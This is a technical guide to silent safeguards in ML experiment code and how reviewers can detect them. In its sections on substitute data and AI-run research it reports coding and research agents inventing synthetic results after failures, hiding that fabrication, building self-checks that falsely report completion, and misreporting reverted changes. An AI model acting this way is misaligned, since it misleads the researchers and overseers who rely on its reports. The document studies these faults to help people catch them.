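Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 and found that they stopped improving on new examples when this collapse began. The collapse began later in fp64 than in fp32, so the fp64 networks improved further. Setting the correct answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped learning in much the same way. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, which produced grokking without weight decay on three standard tasks. That replacement also changes the loss, so the fp64 comparison is clearer evidence that rounding was responsible.

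Barron and colleagues, whose paper also covers the distillation fault described earlier, rewrote softmax and its loss to preserve the small terms. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the standard JAX functions return a loss of 0 instead of the correct 3.0e-8. With the rewrite, they also explained the *slingshot*, a repeated spike in the loss after memorization. These spikes often coincide with jumps in accuracy on new examples, so they had looked like part of how networks learn.

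The spikes occur because Adam divides the gradients by a running average of their recent size. That average decays while the gradients are rounded to zero. When a few examples drop back below the threshold, their gradients become nonzero again, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. The spikes disappeared with the corrected loss. In one task, a spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version went on to reach 85%. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme logits are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

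Neither failure produced a NaN or an error message, so nothing in the program's output pointed to the arithmetic. The faults were in standard, human-written library code, but a coding agent seems to have introduced another in the correction. The code printed in the first version of the paper gave NaN gradients when all but one logit was effectively minus infinity, which happens whenever a language model masks out later words. Barron and colleagues say that their codebase didn't have this bug and blame "an over-eager agent" that simplified the code for publication. The simplified formula was algebraically correct, but computing its derivative involved the logarithm of zero. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found the bug by generating random inputs and checking that the derivatives of each softmax output add up to zero.

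### Specified by the method or added for stability

A normalization step belongs to the method if the published formula or the experiment's protocol includes it and the code computes the mean, length or standard deviation over the same set of values. GRPO's formula includes division by the group's standard deviation, so that step belongs to the method even if it has faults. An assistant that removed the step from a GRPO replication without saying so would be changing the method, just as it would if it added the step to PPO.

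Some methods normalize during training and then restore the original scale. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) standardizes an autoencoder's inputs, then folds the mean and standard deviation back into its weights after training. The finished autoencoder accepts and returns activations at their original scale, so the step doesn't discard their magnitude.

If someone added the step only to stop a run from diverging, the reviewer should find out which values were too large and whether dividing by a fixed constant would work instead. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. For activations, the constant could be the average length of the activation vectors in the training set. Dividing all the values by the same number brings them into a manageable range and keeps their relative sizes. This isn't enough when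 a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Those may need separate treatment, as in Delisle and Tan's correction.

A normalization step usually acts on every case, so its activation rate is 100% and tells the reviewer nothing. The divisor is more informative:

```python
length = x.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
print(condition, length.mean().item(), length.std().item())
x = x / length
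```

If the average length is about 10 on plain prompts and 14 on steered ones, the division shrinks the steered activations by 29% relative to the plain ones. That may be what the researcher wants for a probe that uses only direction, but it removes part of the effect when the goal is to measure how strongly steering changes the activations.

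## Judging exception handling, default values and substitute data

An exception handler can supply a value that the program never computed, whereas clamps, epsilon terms and normalization alter a computed one. To judge a handler, a reviewer needs to know which errors it catches, what it returns, and whether and how the affected cases count toward the average.

### From an error to a false average

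Suppose a researcher is measuring how often a set of attack prompts gets a harmful answer from a model. A second model, the judge, reads each answer and replies in JSON, a structured text format. A coding assistant has written the scoring code:

```python
def attack_succeeded(answer):
    try:
        reply = judge(answer)                  # for example '{"harmful": true}'
        return float(json.loads(reply)["harmful"])
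    except Exception:
        return 0.0

rate = sum(attack_succeeded(a) for a in answers) / len(answers)
```

In one case the judge finds the answer harmful but writes "Here is my verdict:" before the JSON, so `json.loads` raises a `JSONDecodeError`. The function's `except Exception` clause catches this error, as it would nearly any Python error. The function then discards the error message and returns 0.0, the same score it gives a safe answer. If the other four answers in a batch of five score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the reported rate of harmful answers is 40% instead of 60%.

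The same clause catches errors caused by timeouts, by a judge model writing "Harmful" with a capital letter, and by mistakes in the code itself. If the assistant forgot `import json`, every call would fail and the attack success rate would be exactly 0%, which would look like a perfect safety result.

Logging the error doesn't correct the returned value. *AIRA* gives an example of a function that logs a warning when it fails to save its data but still returns the status "ok". If an interpretability script saved activations this way, the next step could read an old file and report results for the wrong model.

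The position of the handler matters too. In the scoring code, each error affects one answer. With a handler around the whole loop, an error at answer 400 of 1,000 would end the loop, and the average might cover only the first 399. If the prompts are sorted by topic, those 399 would not be a random sample.

### Retry, skip, default or substitute

A program that catches an error can respond in four ways:

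| Response | What the program does | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Runs the case again | Complete if the retry works, but some cases may get extra chances |
| Skip | Leaves the case out | Smaller, and perhaps no longer representative |
| Default | Records a fixed value | Full size, but some values are not measurements |
| Substitute | Uses other data or another model | Different from the sample in the write-up |

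For a success rate, the errors from skipping and from a default of zero are easy to work out. Let p be the true rate over all cases, f the share of cases that fail, and r the true rate among the failed cases. Then, apart from sampling error,

```
default of 0:   measured rate = p − f·r
skip:           measured rate = p + f·(p − r) / (1 − f)
```

Defaulting failed cases to zero gives the right answer only if every one of them is truly a zero, and skipping them does so only if they have the same success rate as the rest.

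Retrying failed cases can also bias the result. Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can rerun a failed case automatically. AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and so a better chance of success. Suppose an agent completes a task in 30% of runs, gives a wrong result in 35% and crashes in 35%. If a crash counts as a failure, the success rate is 30%. With one retry after each crash, the rate rises to 30% + 35% × 30% = 40.5%.

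Retries do little harm when the failure is unrelated to the answer, such as a dropped network connection. If only the judge's reply is unreadable, the program should call the judge again and keep the model's original answer.

Substitution can change what an experiment measures. For example, an assistant may write code that loads the original model if the fine-tuned one fails to load. When the load fails, the experiment compares the original model with itself, and fine-tuning appears to have had no effect.

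### A safety evaluation with unequal failures

Two models each receive 1,000 attack prompts, and the true attack success rate is 30% for both. The judge's output cannot be parsed in 20 cases for model A and 200 for model B, perhaps because model B writes longer answers. We first assume that these failures are unrelated to whether the attack worked.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | 980 | 800 |
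| Attacks judged successful | 294 | 240 |
| Rate if failures count as safe | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Rate without the failures | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Rate if failures count as successful attacks | 31.4% | 44.0% |

The scoring code above would report 29.4% and 24.0%. The 5.4-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so a researcher would probably conclude that model B is safer. A default of 1 would instead make model B look much more dangerous.

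Dropping the failures gives the correct 30% for both models, but only because of the assumption. In practice, harmful answers may be harder to grade. The judge may break its JSON by copying code or quotation marks from them, or it may refuse to discuss them. Suppose 60% of model B's 200 failed cases were successful attacks. The readable verdicts would then include only 180 successes, so dropping the failures would give 22.5% and counting them as safe would give 18.0%.

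The first and last rates in the table are bounds that hold whatever the failed cases contain. In the original example, the rate for these 1,000 prompts must lie between 29.4% and 31.4% for model A and between 24% and 44% for model B. Model B could therefore be anywhere from 7.4 points safer to 14.6 points less safe. The distance between the bounds equals the share of failed cases, so adding more prompts doesn't narrow it. (The bounds also assume that the readable verdicts are correct.)

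Grading some of the ungraded answers by hand quickly narrows the range. If the researcher reads a random 50 of model B's 200 ungraded answers and finds 15 successful attacks, the estimate for all 200 is 60. Adding the 240 known successes gives 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points from grading only a sample.

### Failed cases in Inspect

Inspect treats unparsable answers and unparsable verdicts differently. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the standard pattern-matching scorers mark an answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the required format, and keep it in the denominator. If Inspect can't parse the judge's verdict, it records the case as unscored (NaN) and leaves it out of the average. In the safety evaluation, Inspect would therefore report 30.0% for both models, with 20 unscored cases for one and 200 for the other. Excluding these cases is much better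 than scoring them zero by default, but it still relies on the failures being unrelated to the outcome.

A third kind of failure, an exception during a run, can affect the score differently depending on the settings. Inspect's documentation gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one unparsable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the first two. But if the error occurred while the model was working on the task, the `score_on_error` setting can make Inspect score the unfinished attempt. If that attempt is incorrect, the accuracy falls to 1/3. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know this setting for both.

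By default, Inspect stops at the first error. Setting `fail_on_error=0.1` lets a run continue with errors in up to 10% of cases. Inspect doesn't count an unparsable verdict as an error, so model B's 200 failures wouldn't stop the run even under the default setting, and the researcher has to check the unscored count to notice them.

That count can also miss failures. Researchers often run each prompt several times, and by default Inspect averages the repeats before counting. A prompt with one correct repeat and one unscored repeat gets a 1.0 and counts as scored. If every prompt were run twice and had one unscored repeat, the summary would show no unscored cases. The results for individual repeats still show which ones were unscored.

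Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as writing a working cyberattack, need to distinguish refusals from failed attempts. UK AISI notes that Inspect normally passes a refusal to the scorer, which typically gives it zero, the same score as a failed attempt. A model that could do the task but refused would therefore look incapable. The `fail_on_refusal` setting records the refusal as an error instead. However, errors are normally excluded from the denominator, so this setting also changes what the score measures by leaving out the tasks the model refused.

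An assistant makes the same choices when it writes scoring code, usually without documenting them. A reviewer can identify them by passing in one unparsable verdict and checking whether the numerator or denominator changes.

### Substitute data after a failed run

Agents that run whole experiments sometimes invent data after a failure. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine-learning research tasks, most of them on trustworthy AI. AI judges with access to the code and logs concluded that the reported results in eight of the tasks rested on synthetic or placeholder data. In one case, a human reviewer noticed unrealistically good scores, and the logs showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had simulated the results instead.

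In the logs, this often appeared to follow a runtime error or a missing software package. It also happened when the agent was explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. However, the paper's headline figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The model also dates from early 2025.

*PRBench* (2026) reports the same sequence in agents that tried to reproduce published physics results. In several of its 30 tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation and then ran into an error, a calculation that didn't converge, or code that was too slow. Instead of finding the cause, it filled the output files using a simplified formula, hard-coded numbers or a fitted curve. In one task, the plotting scripts drew exponential curves with hard-coded constants instead of plotting the simulation's output. Some of the resulting values were wrong by orders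 of magnitude. The instructions banned hard-coded outputs in this study too.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an Earth-science project in which agents that couldn't fetch a file used a random-number generator to fill variables named as if they held climate-model output. The project now bans synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing. A code checker, which has already caught real cases, stops any program that fills such variables with random numbers.

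These reports don't show whether the agents substitute data because their instructions push them to finish. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested this with three tasks similar to Twiss's missing-column test. Their data files were empty or badly incomplete, so the only honest response was to say that the analysis was impossible. Seven models attempted each task three times with a prompt that forbade them to stop, ask questions or report failure, and three times with a prompt that left those orders out.

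| Outcome | Prompt forbids reporting failure | Orders removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the report with synthetic data | 36 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| Did not disclose the fabrication | 13 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Removing the orders made the agents more open about substituting synthetic data but hardly affected how often they did it. Nearly every model made the same choice about synthetic data in all three attempts at a task, so the evidence effectively comes from about 21 model-and-task pairs per prompt.

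In one case, the file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet didn't disclose this. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that weren't in the data. Yang, Liu and Xu also found that many reports mentioned a limitation in one section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

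### Substitution without a failure

Agents may also replace data they could have used, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* shows how much this can change a reported score. The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the AI scientist systems, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%, respectively.

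The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced its data in five of 20 runs. The reported accuracy was 100% in three of those runs, 97.5% in another and 80.3% in the fifth. Only these five runs exceeded the ceiling, and their scores didn't measure performance on the assigned test.

Agent Laboratory's single synthetic dataset produced a score of 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so substituting data doesn't always give a suspiciously good result. The logged reason for the substitution was faster training or prototyping, so auditors who looked only for errors followed by invented data would miss such cases.

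### Other faults in AI-run research

Newer audits find invented data less often than other faults. Three of them checked papers or code against the agents' own files. *FARS* (2026) summarizes reviews of an automated research system's papers by reviewers who could see the code, logs and raw outputs. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examines code repositories that agents produced with their papers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems, and an AI judge checked the papers against the code and records.

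| Audit | Sample | Invented or hard-coded results | Some other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FARS* | 282 reviews | Fabricated results in 21 | Contradictory numbers in 37 |
| *Beyond the Text* | 96 repositories | 1 case of hard-coded results, no fabricated datasets | 10 substantial differences between claims and code, 7 leaks of data or labels |
| Lee and colleagues | 135 submissions | Hard-coded results in 2 | Paper and code disagree in 90, numbers contradict the records in 85, false claims of completed work in 68 |

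Agents may still invent data despite the low counts. Lee and colleagues put the necessary code and datasets in each agent's workspace beforehand, which removed one common reason for substituting data. The 68 papers in which they found false claims of completed work also describe things that never happened, even if the code contains no made-up numbers.

Audits also define fabrication differently. *RIDAR* (2026), an auditing system for research agents, uses "result fabrication" only for work with no execution record and classifies a false description of work that was done as a reporting fault. An agent that trains a classifier on random numbers and describes them as real data leaves an execution record, so under these definitions it would have committed a reporting fault. Another audit might count this as fabricated data.

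Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 *Into the Unknown* submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for a reported number is a poor check because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. The reviewer needs to identify the run that produced each important number and confirm which data and model it used.

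The failure rate of 114 in 135 submissions is less certain than these individual cases. The best-scoring agent used the same model as the judge, GPT-6-Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a model from another company, twice as many passed.

An agent's own completion check may be unreliable too. In one *Into the Unknown* project, Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A reviewer should compare the results with the original plan, since a run that never started produces no error. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a more direct falsehood, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a developer that it had reverted a forbidden change that was still there.

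Access to the logs and code makes such problems much easier to find. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an AI auditor looked for four other faults, including data leakage and selective reporting. With only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites updated figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. Rerunning the code helps, but it can miss such problems. In eight of the repositories in *Beyond the Text*, the reported numbers were reproducible but the code didn't do what the paper claimed.

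### When catching an error is right

An exception handler belongs in an experiment if it catches a specific, expected error, records it, and leaves the case visibly without a result. The scoring function from the start of the section could become:

```python
failures = []

def attack_succeeded(model, case, answer):
    reply = judge(answer)                       # an error here stops the run
    try:
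        verdict = json.loads(reply)
    except json.JSONDecodeError as error:
        failures.append((model, case, str(error), reply))
        return None                             # no verdict
    return {True: 1.0, False: 0.0}[verdict["harmful"]]
```

The `try` block now contains only the line that can fail in the expected way. A missing import, a misspelled variable, or a verdict that is neither true nor false stops the program. The saved reply lets the researcher grade the case later. For a long run, `judge` can retry a few times after a timeout.

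Returning `None` has an advantage over returning NaN, because Python's `sum` raises an error when it reaches a `None`. A script that forgets about the failures will therefore stop. The protection disappears in pandas, which turns a `None` among numbers into NaN and then skips it. The script should therefore print the number of failures next to each score:

```python
graded = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
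print(f"{model}: {sum(graded) / len(graded):.1%} of {len(graded)} graded, "
      f"{len(scores) - len(graded)} ungraded")
```

For model B, this prints a rate of 30.0% among 800 graded items, with 200 ungraded. A reader can calculate the bounds of 24% and 44% from those numbers.

The researcher should decide before the run how many failures are acceptable. The gap between the bounds equals the failure rate, so detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires either a failure rate well below 5% or grading the failures by hand. A tolerance of 10%, like the one in Inspect's example, would be too high for that.

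A default value is acceptable if the measurement's definition specifies it. For example, an exam may count a blank answer as wrong, and a benchmark may give zero to answers that don't follow its required format. Such a rule should apply only to the tested model's output, because a failure in the judge is not evidence about the model.

If a dataset is missing, the program should stop and name the file it couldn't find. Synthetic data are useful for checking that a pipeline runs, but the researcher should have to select them with an explicit option, and the program should save the results under a separate name. An `except` clause shouldn't load synthetic data, because a failed download would then put them into the experiment.

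## Testing whether a safeguard changed the result

An inventory lists the safeguards that could have affected an experiment. The table gives six tests that help establish whether any of them did, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first needs only the counts already collected.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activation counts between conditions | That a safeguard acted too rarely to explain an effect | How far it moved the result |
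| Make the safeguard raise an error | Where the first out-of-range value came from | How far it moved the result |
| Remove it or vary its constant | The size of the change | Which version is correct |
| Compare with a reference | Which version is correct, for the inputs compared | Errors that the code and the reference share |
| Run cases with a known answer | That the measuring code is wrong | That it is right on real data |
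| Plant a fault | Whether that fault stops the run | Whether other faults would |

### Activation counts

If a counter works and its count is zero, the safeguard didn't change that run. A small count can also be enough to clear it. Suppose every case gets a score between 0 and 1, and the safeguard acts only while the program scores that case. It can then move the score by at most 1. If it acts in a share a_A of the cases in condition A and a_B in condition B, then

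```
change in the difference between the means ≤ a_A + a_B
```

With rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, the change is at most 0.8 percentage points, so the safeguard can't explain a 10-point difference. The clamp in the earlier inventory has rates of 1% and 72%, so the bound is too wide to rule it out as the explanation.

The bound fails if one case can affect another. For example, a safeguard that acts on a single training batch changes the model's weights, which changes every later score.

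A safeguard that rarely activates can still change a ranking, so rankings need a separate check. Suppose a script clamps the average activations of 10,000 neurons at 10 and reports the five most active neurons. If exactly five exceed 10, the clamp changes only 0.05% of the values, but those five neurons tie and their order in the report is arbitrary.

### Turning the safeguard into an error

The reviewer can replace a clamp with a function that stops the run whenever the clamp would have acted:

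```python
class SafeguardActed(BaseException):        # "except Exception" lets this through
    pass

def clamp_or_stop(x, low, high):
    outside = ~((x >= low) & (x <= high))   # NaN counts as outside
    if outside.any():
        raise SafeguardActed(f"outside [{low}, {high}]: {x[outside][:5]}")
    return x
```

If the rerun finishes, the clamp didn't change any values. If it stops, the error message lists the first few out-of-range values and the traceback shows which code produced them. An activation of 14 in a steered run is probably valid, while one of 1e30 suggests a bug.

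A bare `except:` catches even a `BaseException`, so the reviewer should remove those handlers first.

Numerical libraries have built-in modes that raise errors for invalid values:

| Mode | Raises an error when |
|---|---|
| NumPy, `np.seterr(...)` set to `"raise"` | A NumPy operation divides by zero, overflows, underflows or turns valid numbers into NaN |
| PyTorch, `torch.autograd.detect_anomaly()` | The backward pass produces a NaN |
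| JAX, `jax_debug_nans` | An operation or compiled function returns a NaN |

NumPy lets the user choose how to handle each kind of floating-point error separately. By default, it only warns about most of them and ignores underflow, according to a reference page on pydocs. Raising an error on underflow is usually a mistake, because softmax correctly gives very unlikely options a probability of zero.

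According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode*, anomaly mode also prints a traceback of the forward operation behind the failure, and it slows the program. It can miss a NaN that a safeguard has already replaced. For example, `torch.log` of −1 gives NaN, and `nan_to_num` turns this into 0. The gradient through the replacement is zero, so the backward pass stays finite and PyTorch raises no error.

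JAX's NaN-checking mode has a similar gap. According to JAX's documentation, the mode checks a compiled function's output and reruns the function one operation at a time only if it finds a NaN there. It therefore misses any NaN that a `nan_to_num` inside the function has already replaced. Switching compilation off with `jax_disable_jit` makes JAX check every operation, but slows the run. Some NaNs appear only in compiled code, and for these JAX prints a warning and continues. The mode also stops on intentional NaNs, such as those marking missing data.

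None of the three modes reports a clamp or an epsilon term. The modes also raise ordinary exceptions, which an `except Exception` handler will suppress.

### Removing the safeguard

The direct way to measure a safeguard's effect on the result is to run the experiment with and without it. Both runs should use the same *seed*, the number that initializes the random number generator, so that they have the same data order and initial weights.

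The reviewer should first run the unchanged version twice with the same seed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did this before altering the activations of a model that looks for security flaws. The two unaltered runs produced identical texts in every case, so the intervention, not random variation, caused the later change in 15 of 59 verdicts. If the code uses GPU operations that aren't reproducible, the spread between identical runs limits how small a change the test can detect.

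The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures how much steering lowers a probe's accuracy, using code that clamps activations between −10 and 10. Each seed determines the probe's initial weights and which statements go into the training set. Before running the test, the researcher decides that a change of less than 1 percentage point wouldn't matter.

| Seed | Effect with the clamp | Effect without it | Difference |
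|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 |

The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.55. The multiplier for a 95% interval from five values is 2.78, so

```
standard error = 0.55 / √5 = 0.24
95% interval   = 3.0 ± 2.78 × 0.24 = 2.3 to 3.7 points
```

The whole interval lies above 1 point, so the clamp changed the result enough to matter. It reduced the measured effect by more than a third. The out-of-range activations were valid products of steering, so the researcher removes the clamp and reports 8.4 points.

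Without pairing, the same data would have been inconclusive, because treating the two columns as independent samples gives an interval from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero. The results vary widely from seed to seed, and subtracting within each seed removes most of that variation.

An interval from −0.4 to 0.6 would have indicated that the clamp had no important effect, since every value in it is smaller than 1 point in size. An interval from −1.5 to 2.5 would have been inconclusive because it includes both zero and changes large enough to matter, so more seeds would be needed.

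Pairing works less well if the safeguard affects the random numbers. If one version skips a batch or retries a call, the two versions may draw different random numbers from then on. Using separate random generators for the initial weights, the data order and the sampling reduces this problem.

Experiments that don't depend on a seed can pair individual cases instead. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) swapped activations between correct and faulty solutions to the same problem in nine language models. They compared two kinds of swap by subtracting one result from the other within each pair of solutions. Because the 290 pairs came from only 235 problems, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems 50,000 times, keeping each problem's pairs together. Treating related pairs as independent would usually make the estimated uncertainty too small.

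Sometimes removing a safeguard only crashes the run or fills it with NaNs. This shows that some step needed protection or contains a bug, but not how much the safeguard changed the result. To measure that, the reviewer can rewrite the formula, run the step in higher precision or vary the constant. Comparing only the runs that finish isn't a good substitute, because the safeguard probably had the largest effect in the runs that crash without it.

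### Varying the constant

For an epsilon term, the reviewer can repeat the run with constants from 1e-12 to 1e-4, leaving out any that the number format rounds away. If the result hardly changes over several orders of magnitude around the original constant, the choice didn't matter; otherwise, the constant is partly determining the result.

A published study contains enough data to try this. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines whether steering a model toward fear makes it readier to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. It separates two quantities. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe buildings from the others, and the *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it calls a building unsafe. If H is the share of unsafe buildings flagged, F is the share of other buildings flagged, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

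```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2
```

Before steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. With F = 0, z(F) is minus infinity. The study therefore adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, an established correction that it describes openly. After steering, the published values correspond to 28 unsafe buildings and 10 others flagged. Recalculating with smaller constants, and adding twice the constant to each total, gives these results:

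| Added to each count | Fall in sensitivity | Fall in criterion | Ratio of criterion change to sensitivity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as published) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The criterion moves more than the sensitivity in every row, which supports the study's conclusion that steering mainly changes how readily the model gives a warning. But the ratio of the two shifts depends heavily on the constant. Zero false alarms among 28 buildings can't show whether the true rate is 2% or 0.02%, so the estimated rate depends on the correction. The results with smaller constants show that the data leave the ratio uncertain, not that those constants are more accurate than 0.5.

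### Comparing with a reference

When two versions disagree, a reference calculation can show which is right. The easiest one is a rerun in fp64, but it has to start before the error occurs. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dividing 1,933,053,808 by 53, which leaves a remainder of 19. In fp32 the remainder comes out as 35, because fp32 can't store 1,933,053,808 exactly and rounds it up by 16. Converting the rounded number to fp64 would still give 35.

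Rerunning code in higher precision also doesn't remove a safeguard. PyTorch's cosine similarity treats any vector shorter than 1e-8 as if its length were 1e-8. In one program that Sharmin and colleagues tested, a vector had a length of 9.2e-9, so PyTorch returned a similarity of 0.840 instead of 0.910. The program then used 1 minus the similarity as a distance, which turned an 8% error into a 79% error (0.160 instead of 0.090). The same floor applies in fp64, so a higher-precision rerun would have repeated the error. The researchers found it by comparing PyTorch with NumPy.

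A reference calculation should not share the safeguard under test. It can use another library, an independently derived formula, or guaranteed error bounds, as Yang and colleagues did for KL divergence. For GPU code, the comparison can run on a CPU. Rathnasuriya and colleagues show one sum that came out as 799.969 on the CPU and 794.618 on the GPU. The two results will rarely match in every digit, so the reviewer needs to choose a tolerance in advance. Sharmin and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.000001.

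The *Soft Assertion Fuzzer* automatically generates inputs to find ones that cause numerical errors in a program. Its developers tested many inputs to each of 25 numerically unstable functions, using checks and reference calculations to see which ones caused an error. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether raising or lowering a function's input would bring the function closer to an error. The fuzzer uses gradients to turn this prediction into a change to the program's own input, then runs the program again and checks the outcome before reporting a bug.

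The fuzzer found all 79 known bugs in a benchmark and 13 new ones in 15 programs from GitHub. Five other tools each found three bugs in the GitHub programs. The developers had confirmed one of the 13 by publication. Of the 92 failures, 88 involved NaN or infinity, so there is much less evidence that the fuzzer can find results that are finite but wrong, which silent safeguards usually produce. A bug that the fuzzer finds may also not have affected a given experiment, so the reviewer still has to check whether the real data contain inputs that trigger it.

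For training code, a set of working programs can serve as the reference. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which runs programs thought to be correct, infers rules that held throughout, and checks new training runs against those rules. During the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, some layers had identical copies on several GPUs, but a bug caused the code to clip the gradients on only the first GPU. The copies slowly drifted apart while the loss looked normal, and the developers didn't notice for 10 days. TrainCheck had inferred from a working example that such copies should stay equal, and in a small reproduction it detected the bug one training step after clipping began.

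Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Alarms based on loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two. When TrainCheck's rules came from five or six example programs, its false-alarm rate stayed below 2%. It typically slowed programs by less than 2%, although the smallest test program took 1.6 times as long.

TrainCheck records a fingerprint of each tensor instead of its values. It can therefore detect that two copies of a tensor differ by 1e-8, but not that a value is implausibly large. A clamp that acted equally on every GPU would leave the copies identical, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. TrainCheck also doesn't track ordinary Python numbers.

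### Cases with a known answer

Some experiments have inputs for which the right result is certain. In activation patching, the simplest case is to patch a run with its own activations, which shouldn't change the output. Du and colleagues included such self-patches among their controls, along with reruns that had no patch.

Self-patching detects a clamp or normalization step inside the patching code, because the values put back then differ from the originals. It misses a clamp that also acts in the unpatched run. The test also passes if the patch is never applied, for example because the program caught and ignored an error while attaching it.

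A test can't detect a fallback if its correct answer equals the fallback value, so at least one known answer should be nonzero. For a patching score, the reviewer can substitute the final output of the clean run, which should give a score of exactly 1. In the earlier example, the clean and corrupted runs gave 0.4901 and 0.5000, and the code added an epsilon of 0.01 to the denominator. A self-patch of the corrupted run still scores 0 because the numerator is zero, but the full substitution scores −0.0099/0.0001 = −99, which exposes the problem. Comparing two identical distributions is a weak test of KL divergence for the same reason. A better test is (0.5, 0.5) against (0.6, 0.4), which should give 0.020.

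The known-answer case also has to run the code that might contain the safeguard. *FearCaut-Qwen* confirmed that its steering code left the model's output unchanged, bit for bit, when the strength was zero. At zero strength, however, the code returns the original activations without doing the addition. The check shows that the instrumentation changes nothing when switched off, but it wouldn't detect a clamp in the code that adds the steering vector.

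Another kind of test with a known answer checks that an output doesn't depend on something it shouldn't. For instance, a model's prediction for one image usually shouldn't depend on the other images in the batch. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a library of automatic checks for PyTorch models, tests this by replacing one input and checking whether the outputs for the others change. The check found a bug in GCViT, a published image network. Its outputs had an average size of 0.21 and shifted by up to 0.01 depending on the rest of the batch. The same check can catch a normalization step that averages over the batch by mistake.

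Known-answer cases are usually small and simple, so passing them doesn't show that the code handles the large activations or malformed answers in the real data.

### Planted faults

The last test breaks something on purpose, in a copy of the experiment, to see whether the program reports it:

| Planted fault | Acceptable outcome | Sign of a silent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A NaN in one activation | An error, or one case marked as missing | A normal average over all the cases |
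| A missing data file | An error that names the file | A finished run |
| An unreadable verdict from a judge model | One ungraded case in the output | One more answer scored as safe |
| A misspelled setting | An error that names the setting | A run with the default value |

The reviewer should plant one fault at a time, as early in the program as possible, so that it passes through every later safeguard. The reviewer should also run the program with no fault, since a program that always reports an error would otherwise seem to pass the test.

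Gwardys's evaluation shows how much it matters to run the same checks on a healthy version of each model. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models not used to develop *torchtest2*. An older set of checks raised an alarm on 64% of the faulty models, but also on 24% of the healthy ones. Counting only alarms that the healthy version of the same model didn't raise cut the older checks' rate to 40%. By the same rule, *torchtest2* detected 78% of the planted bugs, and a monitor of the first 100 training steps detected 48%. The commonly recommended check that a model can learn a single batch detected 22%.

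A tool that detects planted faults may still miss natural ones. Gwardys also examined 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow and 18 silent training errors from the TrainCheck project. Only three in each group were of a kind that *torchtest2* could detect. Many of the others were in the data, the metrics or elsewhere outside the model. Similarly, planting a NaN shows what the program does with a NaN at that point, but shows little about what it does with a wrong label or a stale file.

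### Safeguards that mask one another

Removing one safeguard may seem to change nothing because another takes over. In the earlier probe script, the clamp hides an infinite activation. Without the clamp, the normalization step turns the infinity into NaN, and pandas drops the case. The printed average is finite either way, so the reviewer could easily conclude that the clamp didn't matter.

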